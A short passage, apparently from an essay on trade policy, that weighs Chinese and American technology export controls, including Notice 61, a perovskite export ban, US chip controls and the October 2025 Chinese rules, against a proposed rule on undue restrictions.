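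A rule against undue restrictions on technology would apply to Beijing as well, covering Notice 61 and the ban on exporting perovskite technology along with the American chip controls. A developing country could adopt China's argument in full and present it to both governments. China's conduct gives such a country good reason to doubt that Beijing would obey the rule once it became inconvenient. That doubt is a reason to want firm commitments from China, but it does not justify the American controls.

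The United States also has a consistency problem. When China announced the October 2025 rules, Washington threatened a 100 per cent tariff and new export controls on critical software. Yet China had borrowed heavily from American practice in its rules on foreign-made goods, and as MOFCOM pointed out, the American threshold for foreign products is zero in some cases. Washington could argue that its rules are narrower because advanced processors have more obvious military uses than the magnets in a washing machine. That would be an argument about necessity, the standard China accepts for dual-use controls.
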